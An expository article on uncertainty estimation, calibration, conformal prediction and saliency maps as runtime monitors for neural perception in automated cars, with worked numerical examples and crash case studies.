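# Uncertainty estimation and saliency maps as tools for the runtime safety of machine perception

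## What can go wrong in machine perception, and what can be noticed while it runs?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into objects, lanes, distances and free space. In automated cars, and in many drones and other robots, neural networks perform most of this conversion. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical parameters. A training procedure adjusts these parameters until the program's outputs match human labels on a collection of example images. Nobody writes down rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so there are no such rules to check the finished network against.

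These networks make errors, and a wrong output has the same form as a right one. Researchers have developed two kinds of tools that might help tell them apart. Uncertainty estimates quantify how much an output should be trusted, and saliency maps show which parts of an image influenced it.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb forty metres ahead, next to a parked van. The front camera records a frame, a grid of coloured pixels, and passes it to an object detector, a network that outputs a list of the objects it detects. Each entry contains a box (the pixel coordinates of a rectangle around the object), a class from a list that the developers fixed before training, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For this frame the list might be "person, 0.91", "van, 0.88" and "bicycle, 0.22". Software then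 drops every entry below some cut-off, say 0.5, which removes the bicycle. A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of being right only if the network's scores are well calibrated.

The later stages work from the list, not the pixels. A tracker links the person's box to boxes in earlier frames and estimates the person's distance and speed. A prediction module projects that movement a few seconds ahead, and a planner brakes if the predicted path crosses the car's. At a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, and it covers another 14 metres for every second before the brakes act. Starting from 40 metres, the whole chain has a little under two seconds to reach the right decision.

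### Errors in the list and errors in the image

Five things can go wrong with this frame.

| Error | In the example frame | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | The box fits the pedestrian, but its class is "bicycle" | The prediction module expects a cyclist's path |
| Misplaced box | The box covers half the pedestrian and a strip of road | The distance or the lane comes out wrong |
| Missed object | No box covers the pedestrian | The planner has no reason to brake |
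| False object | A "person" box covers a shadow | The car brakes for nothing |
| Degraded image | Low sun washes out half the frame | Any of the other four, often several at once |

The first four correspond to a standard scheme, *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which is based on overlap, the area that the predicted box and the true box share divided by the total area they cover together. A box with the right class counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5, as misplaced if it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and as background if it is lower. A box of the right size shifted sideways by half the pedestrian's width has an overlap of one third, so it counts as an error. The scheme also has categories for duplicate boxes and for boxes with both the wrong class and the wrong position.

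How much an error matters depends on the task. Bolya and colleagues point out that a rough position may be enough for a tumour, since a doctor can correct it, while a robot hand needs a precise one. The consequences vary even more in driving, where missing a pedestrian can be fatal but labelling a tree as a street lamp may change nothing.

Missed objects are especially hard to catch with a tool that grades the detector's output. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, trained an estimator that assigns each predicted box a probability for each of six outcomes, so a pedestrian without a box gets no probability. A degraded image, by contrast, is a fault in the input, and a check on the camera could in principle detect it before the detector produces any output.

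A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how a classification error can cause further errors in later processing. An automated test car operated by Uber struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Investigators from the NTSB, the US agency that examines transport accidents, used the software's records to reconstruct what had happened. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and then as a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her tracking history. Without that history, it predicted that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor or system failure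 during the trip.

But the flickering labels were in the data for seconds before the collision, so a program that watched for them would have had a signal to react to.

### Why testing leaves gaps

Developers usually test a network on images set aside from the same collection as its training images. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, identify this as the core of the problem, because a good result on such a test does not predict performance in conditions that the collection lacks. Driving the same road more often does not necessarily add those conditions. Uber's fleet had already covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times, yet the system was still not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

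An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the network was trained on. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives several road examples. A dog runs across the street, but the network has no class for dogs. A pedestrian detector trained on summer images is given images of people in winter coats. A truck lies on its side, or fog changes every pixel without changing the meaning of the scene. The dog is the hardest case because every answer the network can give is wrong.

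Ferreira and colleagues also warn against equating unfamiliar inputs with errors. A detector may work well in fog, and it may miss a pedestrian in a clear-day scene that resembles thousands of its training images.

### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor runs beside the perception network and raises an alarm when the network's output should not be relied on. It has to do this without knowing the correct answer, because the images a car records while driving have no labels. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) sort monitors by which part of the system they examine. Some check the input, for instance for sensor noise. Others compare activity inside the network with its range during training. A third group checks the outputs for problems such as low confidence or objects that appear and vanish between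 frames. The survey concludes that no single monitor covers every risk, and that monitors complement testing but cannot replace it.

After an alarm, the system needs a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping, using another sensor or alerting a driver. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors do not cover what happens after the alarm, and that complex vehicles tend to fall back on a human driver or on emergency braking. Handing over to a driver is dangerous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and so is stopping suddenly on a motorway.

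Millions of cars on the road already carry a monitor of this sort. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software to detect when conditions such as glare have degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver as part of the fallback. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the collision. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and it covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having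 to recall FSD*.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many monitors start from an estimate of uncertainty, which the literature divides into two kinds by source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Suppose a distant figure in a street scene is fifteen pixels tall and blurred at dusk. The frame does not contain enough detail to tell whether the figure is a person or a post, and training the model on more images would not add that detail.

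Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Suppose a three-wheeled delivery vehicle pulls out close to the camera in good light. The image is clear, but the training data included no such vehicle. Suitable training data could fill that gap, which is why Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call epistemic uncertainty reducible, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, which they call irreducible.

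*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) showed how one network could estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for the same image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses one of the paper's street scenes, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. Aleatoric uncertainty is high along the border between road and pavement, where the people who labelled the training images tend to make mistakes. Epistemic uncertainty is high across a stretch of pavement apparently unlike anything in the training set.

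The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on context, according to *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022). The blurred figure, for example, may no longer be ambiguous through a longer lens or half a second later. The distinction is still useful for a monitor because epistemic uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs. For this reason, *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (2021) rates it as the more useful kind for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Developers can also use it to decide which images to collect. But when a car must decide immediately whether to brake, the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede.

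Both definitions describe what an ideal estimate would capture. A real network can be wrong even when its estimates of both kinds of uncertainty are low, and a second type of evidence would be most useful in those cases.

### What a saliency map might add

A saliency map is an image that marks how strongly each region of the input influenced an output. It might reveal an error that is not apparent from the confidence score. For example, if a detector outputs "person, 0.95" mainly because of the painted stripes of a crossing, the map would be bright on the stripes and dark on the supposed person.

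People can use a saliency map in two separate ways. An engineer can inspect it after a failure, or before release, to learn what the network has picked up from its training data. A program can also process the map on every frame and raise an alarm without human review. Rahman and colleagues describe an early attempt at this automatic use, in which a second network learned to predict a steering network's errors from saliency maps. Schotschneider and colleagues also distinguish the two uses, and class the examination of a network's internals as mainly an aid to understanding and debugging, though one that can feed into a safety mechanism. Evidence for one use does not carry over to the other, because an engineer can spend hours on a single map, while a monitor has a fraction of a second and needs a rule for what counts as suspicious.

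### Counting alarms, and timing them

Three numbers describe how well a monitor's alarms match real failures. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 frames, 100 show fog that was absent from the training data. The detector makes a serious error in 20 frames, 12 foggy and 8 clear. A monitor that flags every foggy frame and no others raises 100 alarms.

- Recall is the share of failures that raise an alarm: 12 of 20, or 60%.
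- Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to a real failure: 12 of 100, or 12%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of unproblematic frames that raise an alarm anyway: 88 of 980, or 9%.

So a flawless detector of out-of-distribution inputs can be a mediocre detector of failures. (Papers on object detection use the first two words for boxes as well: there, recall is the share of real objects that get a correct box, and precision the share of boxes that are correct.)

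Precision also depends on how rare failures are. If the 20 failures occurred among 10,000 frames, a monitor with the same recall and false alarm rate would raise 12 correct alarms and nearly 900 false ones, and its precision would fall to about 1%. Because a better perception network fails less often, it is harder to build a monitor for it whose alarms are worth acting on.

False alarms also reduce safety when the measures designers take against them delay the response to a real hazard. Uber's engineers worried that their test car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they made the software suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. In the Tempe collision, that second ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and an alert sounded only when it ended. The operator, who was supposed to take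 over in an emergency, had been looking down until about one second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

The alert was correct and would count as a success in a table of recall and precision, but it was useless. Volvo later simulated its factory-fitted safety system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. With ideal sensors, the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

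An uncertainty estimate or a saliency map should therefore be judged at runtime by whether it gives a correct warning early enough for a useful reaction. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, the US regulator NHTSA asks Tesla much the same question: how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long the driver then waits for an alert, and how long after the alert the system disengages.

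## Can a network's own confidence score be trusted?

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least extra computation is the confidence score a detection network already assigns to each box. A monitor could raise an alarm when these scores are low, but this works only if low scores and errors tend to occur together. The way the scores are calculated gives several reasons to doubt that they do.

### From logits to confidence

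The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, which may be positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose an image patch produces logits of 4 for "person", 2 for "bicycle" and 0 for "van". Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63. Dividing each by this total gives about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The largest, 0.87, is the usual confidence score.

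Predictive entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k with natural logarithms, takes all the classes into account. It equals 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes have the same probability. In the example it is 0.44 out of a possible 1.10. Two outputs with the same top score can have different entropies. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04.

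Neither number measures how familiar the input is. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so −6, −8 and −10 also give 0.87 for the first class. Three strongly negative logits might indicate that the patch resembles none of the classes, but the division removes that information. The outputs also have to add up to 1, so the network assigns all the probability to its known classes even for the dog from the earlier example, which belongs to none of them.

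The score can even rise as inputs become less like the training data. The last layer multiplies the network's internal features by fixed weights, so an image that produces the same pattern of features at twice the strength produces logits about twice as large. Larger logits in the same proportions give a higher top score. For example, multiplying logits of 8, 4 and 0 by 1.5 raises the top score from 0.98 to 0.998. This can happen even if no training image produced features that strong.

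Training also pushes the scores upward. The usual classifier loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss keeps falling as the gap between the logits widens, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Guo and colleagues concluded in 2017 that deep networks are systematically overconfident, a result that *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) reviews.

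Many object detectors apply a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to each class's logit z separately instead of using softmax. All the scores can then be low at once, so the detector could in principle leave the dog unlabelled. But the sigmoid does not ensure that an unfamiliar shape produces low logits.

### What a detector's score leaves out

Many detectors calculate the score by multiplying the objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) by the probability of the chosen class, as Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. An objectness score of 0.95 and a class probability of 0.96 would give the pedestrian in the earlier example its score of 0.91. They warn that this score often over- or underestimates the true uncertainty and has no statistical guarantee.

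Neither factor measures how well the box fits. Zouzou and colleagues studied cameras that locate a runway during landing. Their two detectors reached a mean average precision (mAP, a summary of precision and recall over all score cut-offs) of 97% and 98% under the usual overlap rule, but only 0.8% and 1.3% when each box also had to contain the entire runway. The next stage crops the image to the box and looks for the runway's four corners, so a box that misses part of the runway can cut off corners. With fewer than three corners, the aircraft's estimated position becomes unreliable.

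So a box needs an uncertainty of its own, in pixels or metres.

### Learning a variance with the prediction

Suppose a network estimates a pedestrian's distance. Instead of a single number μ, it can output both μ and a spread σ, which together describe a bell curve of plausible distances. The curve assigns the true distance y the density

exp(−(y−μ)² / (2σ²)) / √(2πσ²)

A good output makes this density high, which is the same as making its negative logarithm low. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant ½ log 2π gives the training loss:

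(y−μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term is the squared error, scaled down when σ is large. The second grows with σ, so the network cannot keep lowering its loss by increasing the spread for every distance. With a 2-metre error and σ = 0.5, the loss is 4/0.5 + ½ log 0.25 = 8 − 0.69, or about 7.3. With σ = 2, it is 4/8 + ½ log 4 = 0.5 + 0.69, or about 1.2.

| Spread σ | Loss for an error of 0.2 m | Loss for an error of 2 m |
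|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | −0.6 | 7.3 |
| 2 m | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 m | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best σ² for a single example equals its squared error. That error is not available when the network makes its prediction, so the best σ² for a group of similar-looking images is the group's average squared error. If small, blurred figures at dusk tend to produce large distance errors during training, the network learns to output a large σ for such figures, without needing any uncertainty labels.

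*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss for the position of three-dimensional boxes. The network outputs u = log σ² rather than σ, which keeps the variance positive and turns the loss into ½[(y−μ)² exp(−u) + u]. For a vehicle's heading, the paper replaces the bell curve with a distribution on a circle, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same direction.

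The learned variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, and Kendall and Gal used the same loss for that purpose in 2017. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work reporting that this variance rises with occlusion, distance and poor image quality in object detection. The variance does not capture what the network has failed to learn. For the three-wheeled delivery vehicle that was absent from the training data, the network extrapolates both μ and σ, so a sharp, well-lit image may well produce a small σ despite a large error in μ.

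The bell curve is also an assumption, and it can be a poor one. A car approaching an obstacle may be able to steer left or right, but a curve with a single peak between those options favors driving straight into the obstacle. Hoffmann and Klein, in *Marginally Calibrated Response Distributions for End-to-End Learning in Autonomous Driving*, argue that steering predictions need several peaks for this reason. They add that networks that output such distributions are easy to train, but their predicted probabilities often don't match reality.

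One can test a learned variance by counting how many true values fall within a given distance of the prediction. If the bell curves are right, 80% should lie within 1.28σ and 95% within 1.96σ. Beemelmanns and colleagues average the gap between stated and observed percentages over all levels. For box positions from a camera-based detector on nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving, the average gap was 4.4 percentage points. A version trained in Boston and tested in Singapore had a gap of 10.1 points, and rescaling its variances on Boston data reduced this only to 8.6.

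### Calibration and temperature scaling

A network's class scores are calibrated if outputs with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. The standard summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Outputs are grouped into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between mean score and observed accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of outputs in each.

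Suppose a network produces 1,000 outputs, sorted into two bins by score. The first bin holds 600 outputs with an average score of 0.90. Of these, 480 are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between score and accuracy is 0.10. The second bin holds 400 outputs with an average score of 0.40. Of these, 180 are right, so the accuracy is 0.45 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the outputs, which is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

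A low ECE does not mean that the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. A network that is right 70% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but a monitor could not use that score to detect errors. Similarly, the distributions predicted by Hoffmann and Klein's model, averaged over all images, match the distribution of steering angles in the training data by design, but a model that output that same overall distribution for every image would match it too. Hoffmann and Klein therefore also compare how accurate the individual predictions are.

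Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a simple repair. It divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. At T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the top probability falls from about 0.87 to 0.67 and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83. Engineers choose T by minimising −log p for the correct class on labelled images kept out of training.

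Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes, so it does not change the network's accuracy. With sigmoid scores and a single temperature T, it also preserves the order of all boxes across all images. In that case, it changes what a score of 0.8 means but cannot move a wrong box below a right one that had scored lower.

Beemelmanns and colleagues calibrated a camera detector's confidence scores on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and tested it on the rest. Its calibration error was 8.6% without correction, 7.9% with one temperature for all classes and 5.3% with a separate temperature for each class. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed precision, lowered the error to 3.0% when fitted per class. For a lidar detector, the same method cut the error from 15.5% to 1.9%.

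All these corrections are fitted to data from familiar conditions. When Beemelmanns and colleagues applied ten kinds of corruption, such as heavy snow, to the test data, the camera detector with a temperature per class had an error of 10.3%, more than the uncorrected detector had on clean data. With isotonic regression, the error rose from 3.0% to 7.4%. Both errors were still lower than the 13.0% without correction. Their own method adjusts the correction according to how closely the detector's internal features for an object resemble those of correctly detected training objects. It lowered the best error on the corrupted data only slightly, to 7.2%, but in the move from Boston to Singapore it lowered the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

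Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier's calibration error was below 2% on digits like those it was trained on and about 16% on digits from another dataset. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the error can be overconfidence or underconfidence, and can vary with an object's class and size. A single T fitted in good weather cannot correct all of these errors.

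### What changes for object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong, but a detector may output hundreds of boxes, and someone must first decide which ones count as correct. The usual approach matches boxes to real objects by overlap, then compares their confidence scores with their precision. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes how Küppers and colleagues also sorted boxes by position and size, because a detector can be well calibrated for large objects in the centre of the image and poorly calibrated for small ones at the edge.

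The rule for matching boxes to objects can greatly affect the measured calibration error. Beemelmanns and colleagues count a box as correct if its centre lies within 2 metres of the object's. In a stricter version, a box that is 1 metre off counts as only half correct. The uncorrected camera detector's error is 8.6% under the first rule and 27.2% under the second, while the lidar detector's is 15.5% and 17.4%. Which detector looks better calibrated therefore depends on whether users care about position.

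Missed objects have no score, so they never enter the calculation. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam footage, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. The table shows the results for one detector, YOLO11m.

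| Measure for YOLO11m | Clear day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| mAP, averaged over four classes | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Precision for people | 75% | 74% |
| Recall for people | 55% | 36% |

At night the detector found far fewer people, yet its calibration error went down. Calibration error covers only the boxes that the detector outputs, and those were about as reliable as before. Mahin and colleagues interpret the low values as steady agreement between confidence and correctness. This is true of the boxes, but it would be dangerous to judge the whole detector this way, because calibration error ignores the people it missed.

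Low-scoring boxes may also make such figures look better than they are. Detectors output many boxes with scores near zero, almost all of them wrong. These boxes are easy to calibrate and can outweigh the boxes that a planner would use, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists them as a drawback of using ECE for detection. Some researchers therefore measure calibration only on boxes above the score cut-off.

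Another of the five detectors, DETR, had a calibration error of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. But its mAP was only 0.28 on clear days. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors with largely the same settings, so the result may reflect poor training rather than a weakness in DETR's design.

Calibrated scores can help a user decide rationally which boxes to keep. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) consider a user who would accept λ false boxes to avoid one missed object. If a box is real with probability p, keeping it adds 1 − p false boxes on average, while dropping it misses p objects on average, which is as bad as λp false boxes. Keeping it is therefore better when p is above 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. They fitted the probabilities on BDD100K, where they were almost perfectly calibrated. But in real fog, 17% of the boxes with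 predicted probabilities near 9.1% were real, so the rule would discard some boxes worth keeping.

### Conformal prediction for boxes

Calibration methods adjust a score and leave the user to check how well the adjustment worked. Conformal prediction instead starts from a coverage rate that the user chooses, such as 90%, and computes the margin width needed to reach it. It works with any detector and needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Ries and colleagues trace the method to Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002) and Vovk and colleagues (2005), and its use for object detection to de Grancey and colleagues (2022).

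The common version, split conformal prediction, goes as follows for bounding boxes.

1. Engineers train a detector and then leave it unchanged.
2. They run it on labelled images that it has not seen, and pair its boxes with the real objects.
3. For each pair, they measure by how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole object. This is the error of that pair.
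4. They sort the errors. With 99 errors and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest. Say it is 12 pixels.
5. In operation, the software enlarges every predicted box by 12 pixels on each side.

If nothing distinguishes a new box from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. In 90 of those ranks, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, so a margin of that size, 12 pixels, is wide enough with a probability of at least 90%. For n old errors and a permitted failure rate α, the rank of the error to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

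A single margin treats all four sides alike. Engineers can instead set a separate margin for each side by dividing the permitted failure rate by four. A 90% guarantee for the whole box then requires 97.5% per side, and with 99 errors per side, each side's margin is its 98th smallest error. This method is cautious because the sides of a badly placed box tend to be wrong together.

A fixed margin in pixels also fits small objects badly. Adding 12 pixels to each side would make a 15-pixel-tall box 39 pixels tall, but would hardly change the box around a nearby truck. Engineers can instead make the margin proportional to the size of the box. Alternatively, they can use the learned variance. They divide each error by its σ, find the 90th smallest ratio, and multiply it by the σ of each new box to get that box's margin. The guarantee holds even if the σ values are poor, but good values give narrow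 margins to easy objects and wide margins to hard ones.

Ries and colleagues compared fixed and variance-based margins on three driving datasets, allowing a 10% failure rate for each side of a box. Because the four sides may fail in different cases, this guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. In the runway study, Zouzou and colleagues aimed for 70% coverage.

| Study | Data | Guaranteed coverage | Observed coverage |
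|---|---|---|---|
| Ries and colleagues | KITTI, driving scenes | 60% | 71–75% |
| Ries and colleagues | BDD, dashcam images | 60% | 71–74% |
| Ries and colleagues | CODA, unusual road scenes | 60% | 69–72% |
| Zouzou and colleagues | LARD, runway images | 70% | 74–77% |

Coverage exceeded the guarantee everywhere, as expected when the allowed error is divided cautiously among the sides of the box. Variance-based margins covered two to four percentage points fewer boxes than fixed margins but fitted better. On KITTI, the average overlap between the enlarged box and the real box rose from 75% to 80%. In the runway study, the margins averaged only 7 to 12 pixels, and the strict mAP, which requires the box to contain the whole runway, rose from about 1% to more than 50%.

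These coverage rates are low for a safety function. At 77%, nearly one box in four still cuts off part of the runway. A stricter target raises coverage but makes the boxes larger. When Ries and colleagues halved the target failure rate per side on KITTI, in a version that also allowed for uncertainty about the class, coverage rose from about 76% to 88%, and the overlap with fixed margins fell from 68% to 59%.

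The same procedure can produce sets of labels, such as "person or cyclist", that contain the true class at a chosen rate. Smaller sets are more useful. On KITTI, Ries and colleagues reached 99.85% coverage with an average of 1.8 classes per set. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) tested many configurations on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. In one, the label sets met their target but held about 41 classes each.

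A conformal guarantee can hold even for a poor detector, because the margins grow until they cover its errors. When Taylor and colleagues repeated some of these experiments, their enlarged boxes were much smaller than the published ones. In one configuration, the published boxes had grown by a factor of about 4.5, compared with 1.2 in the repeat. They concluded that the most likely cause was the official software, which misplaces boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. Both versions came close to the target of 5% localisation error, so the guarantee had held despite the probable bug, which showed only in the size of the boxes.

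### An average over cases

The counting argument depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every order in which the old and new cases could have arrived is equally likely. Images drawn at random from one large pool satisfy it. Video is a harder case because a hundred consecutive frames from one street are nearly identical and give far less information than a hundred frames from different streets.

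Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over both the new images and the possible sets of held-out images, as Andéol and colleagues stress. With 99 errors, a particular margin's coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%, though coverage can be worse with an unlucky set. A larger set reduces this variation.

A more serious limit is that the guarantee holds only on average over new images, and more data does not change this. Suppose six in seven frames show daytime scenes, where the margin covers 95% of objects, and one in seven shows a night scene, where it covers 60%. Overall coverage is 90%, so the guarantee holds, but a car that drives only at night gets 60%. Andéol and colleagues cite a proof that a guarantee for the particular scene in front of the car is impossible without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate separately for each class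 or type of condition, but every group then needs enough data of its own. Ries and colleagues quote a recommendation of about 1,000 examples per class, which their datasets do not reach for the rarer classes.

When weather or location changes, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Ries and colleagues present CODA as a case of changed conditions, but its coverage figures do not test this failure. They trained the detector on BDD but appear to have set the margins with CODA images. If so, only the detector faced unfamiliar data, which the theory allows. A car that enters fog for the first time has no labelled fog images with which to set new margins.

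Taylor and colleagues tested such a change for missed objects rather than box edges. They used conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to control an average loss, here the share of real objects in an image that the detector misses. The procedure adjusts the detector's score cut-off instead of a margin, choosing the highest cut-off at which the average loss on n held-out images, multiplied by n/(n + 1) and then added to 1/(n + 1), stays within the chosen limit. The guarantee therefore covers missed objects, which have no box to add a margin to.

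A confidence cut-off calibrated on clear days in BDD100K to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night. On DAWN, a set of about 900 real images of fog, rain, sand and snow, a single cut-off for all four conditions missed 25% of objects in fog and exceeded the 20% limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Calibrating separately for each condition restored the 20% limit everywhere. This produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image on DAWN, but 43 to 117 at night on BDD100K, too many for any planner to brake for. Even at the lowest cut-off, the detector gave 11% to 18% of objects no matching box, so no cut-off could have met a much stricter limit.

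Some researchers try to correct for a shift without new labels. One approach gives more weight to held-out images that resemble current conditions. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the remaining error depends on how far the two distributions differ, which nobody knows in practice. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled images from the new conditions instead. In its fog tests on image classifiers, coverage ranged from about 40% to 97% depending on the setting and the correction.

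Calibrating for each condition in advance requires the car to detect which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog, the only condition on DAWN in which the shared cut-off had failed.

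## What do Bayesian methods, dropout and ensembles add, and what do they cost?

The scores, variances and margins described so far come from a single trained network, and none of them reliably shows what that network has failed to learn. Bayesian methods, dropout and ensembles compare the outputs of several networks that fit the training data about equally well. These networks should agree where the data determine the answer. They are less likely to agree on something the data lacked, such as the three-wheeled delivery vehicle, so their disagreement can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. These methods require more computation, often several times that of the original network.

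### Averaging over possible networks

A Bayesian neural network assigns probabilities to many possible sets of weights (the network's numerical parameters). It starts from a prior, p(w), which describes how plausible each set of weights w is before training. Bayes' rule then takes the training data D into account:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The result, called the posterior, is high for weights that explain the training labels well. To predict the label y of a new image x, the method averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

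p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose only three sets of weights were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the predicted probabilities that a figure at the roadside is a person were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, the weighted average would be 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.73.

For a large network, nobody can compute this average exactly. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025) tests Depth Anything V2, a pretrained network that estimates distances from a single image. The smallest version tested has about 25 million weights. Trying ten values for each weight would mean running 10^25,000,000 networks on the whole training set. The average also has no exact formula, because a network's output is a complicated, nonlinear function of its weights.

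Markov chain Monte Carlo approximates the average by walking randomly through the space of weights, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It approaches the exact answer if it runs long enough, but that takes far too long for routine use. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat long runs as a reference standard and report that approximations needing less computation often differ from it substantially.

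### Variational inference and the Laplace approximation

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually an independent bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the centres and widths of these curves to maximise

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average fit to the training data for weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. This objective avoids computing the intractable p(D). *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) states that log p(D) equals the objective plus the divergence between q and the true posterior. Since log p(D) is constant, raising the objective brings q closer to the posterior.

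In operation, the software runs the network on each frame repeatedly, each time with a new set of weights drawn from q. It then averages the outputs and measures their spread. Each weight needs a centre and a width, so the number of parameters doubles.

The Laplace approximation starts from an already trained network and measures how sharply the training loss L rises as the weights move away from their final values w*. For a single weight, the loss near its minimum is roughly L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)², where h is the curvature. If the loss includes the prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so the approximation is a bell curve around w* with variance 1/h. The higher the curvature, the more precisely the data determine the weight.

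With many weights, h becomes a matrix with one row and one column per weight, so 25 million weights give about 600 trillion entries. Engineers therefore simplify the matrix or restrict the method to the last layer. A last layer that connects 512 features to ten classes has 5,120 weights, so its matrix has a manageable 26 million entries.

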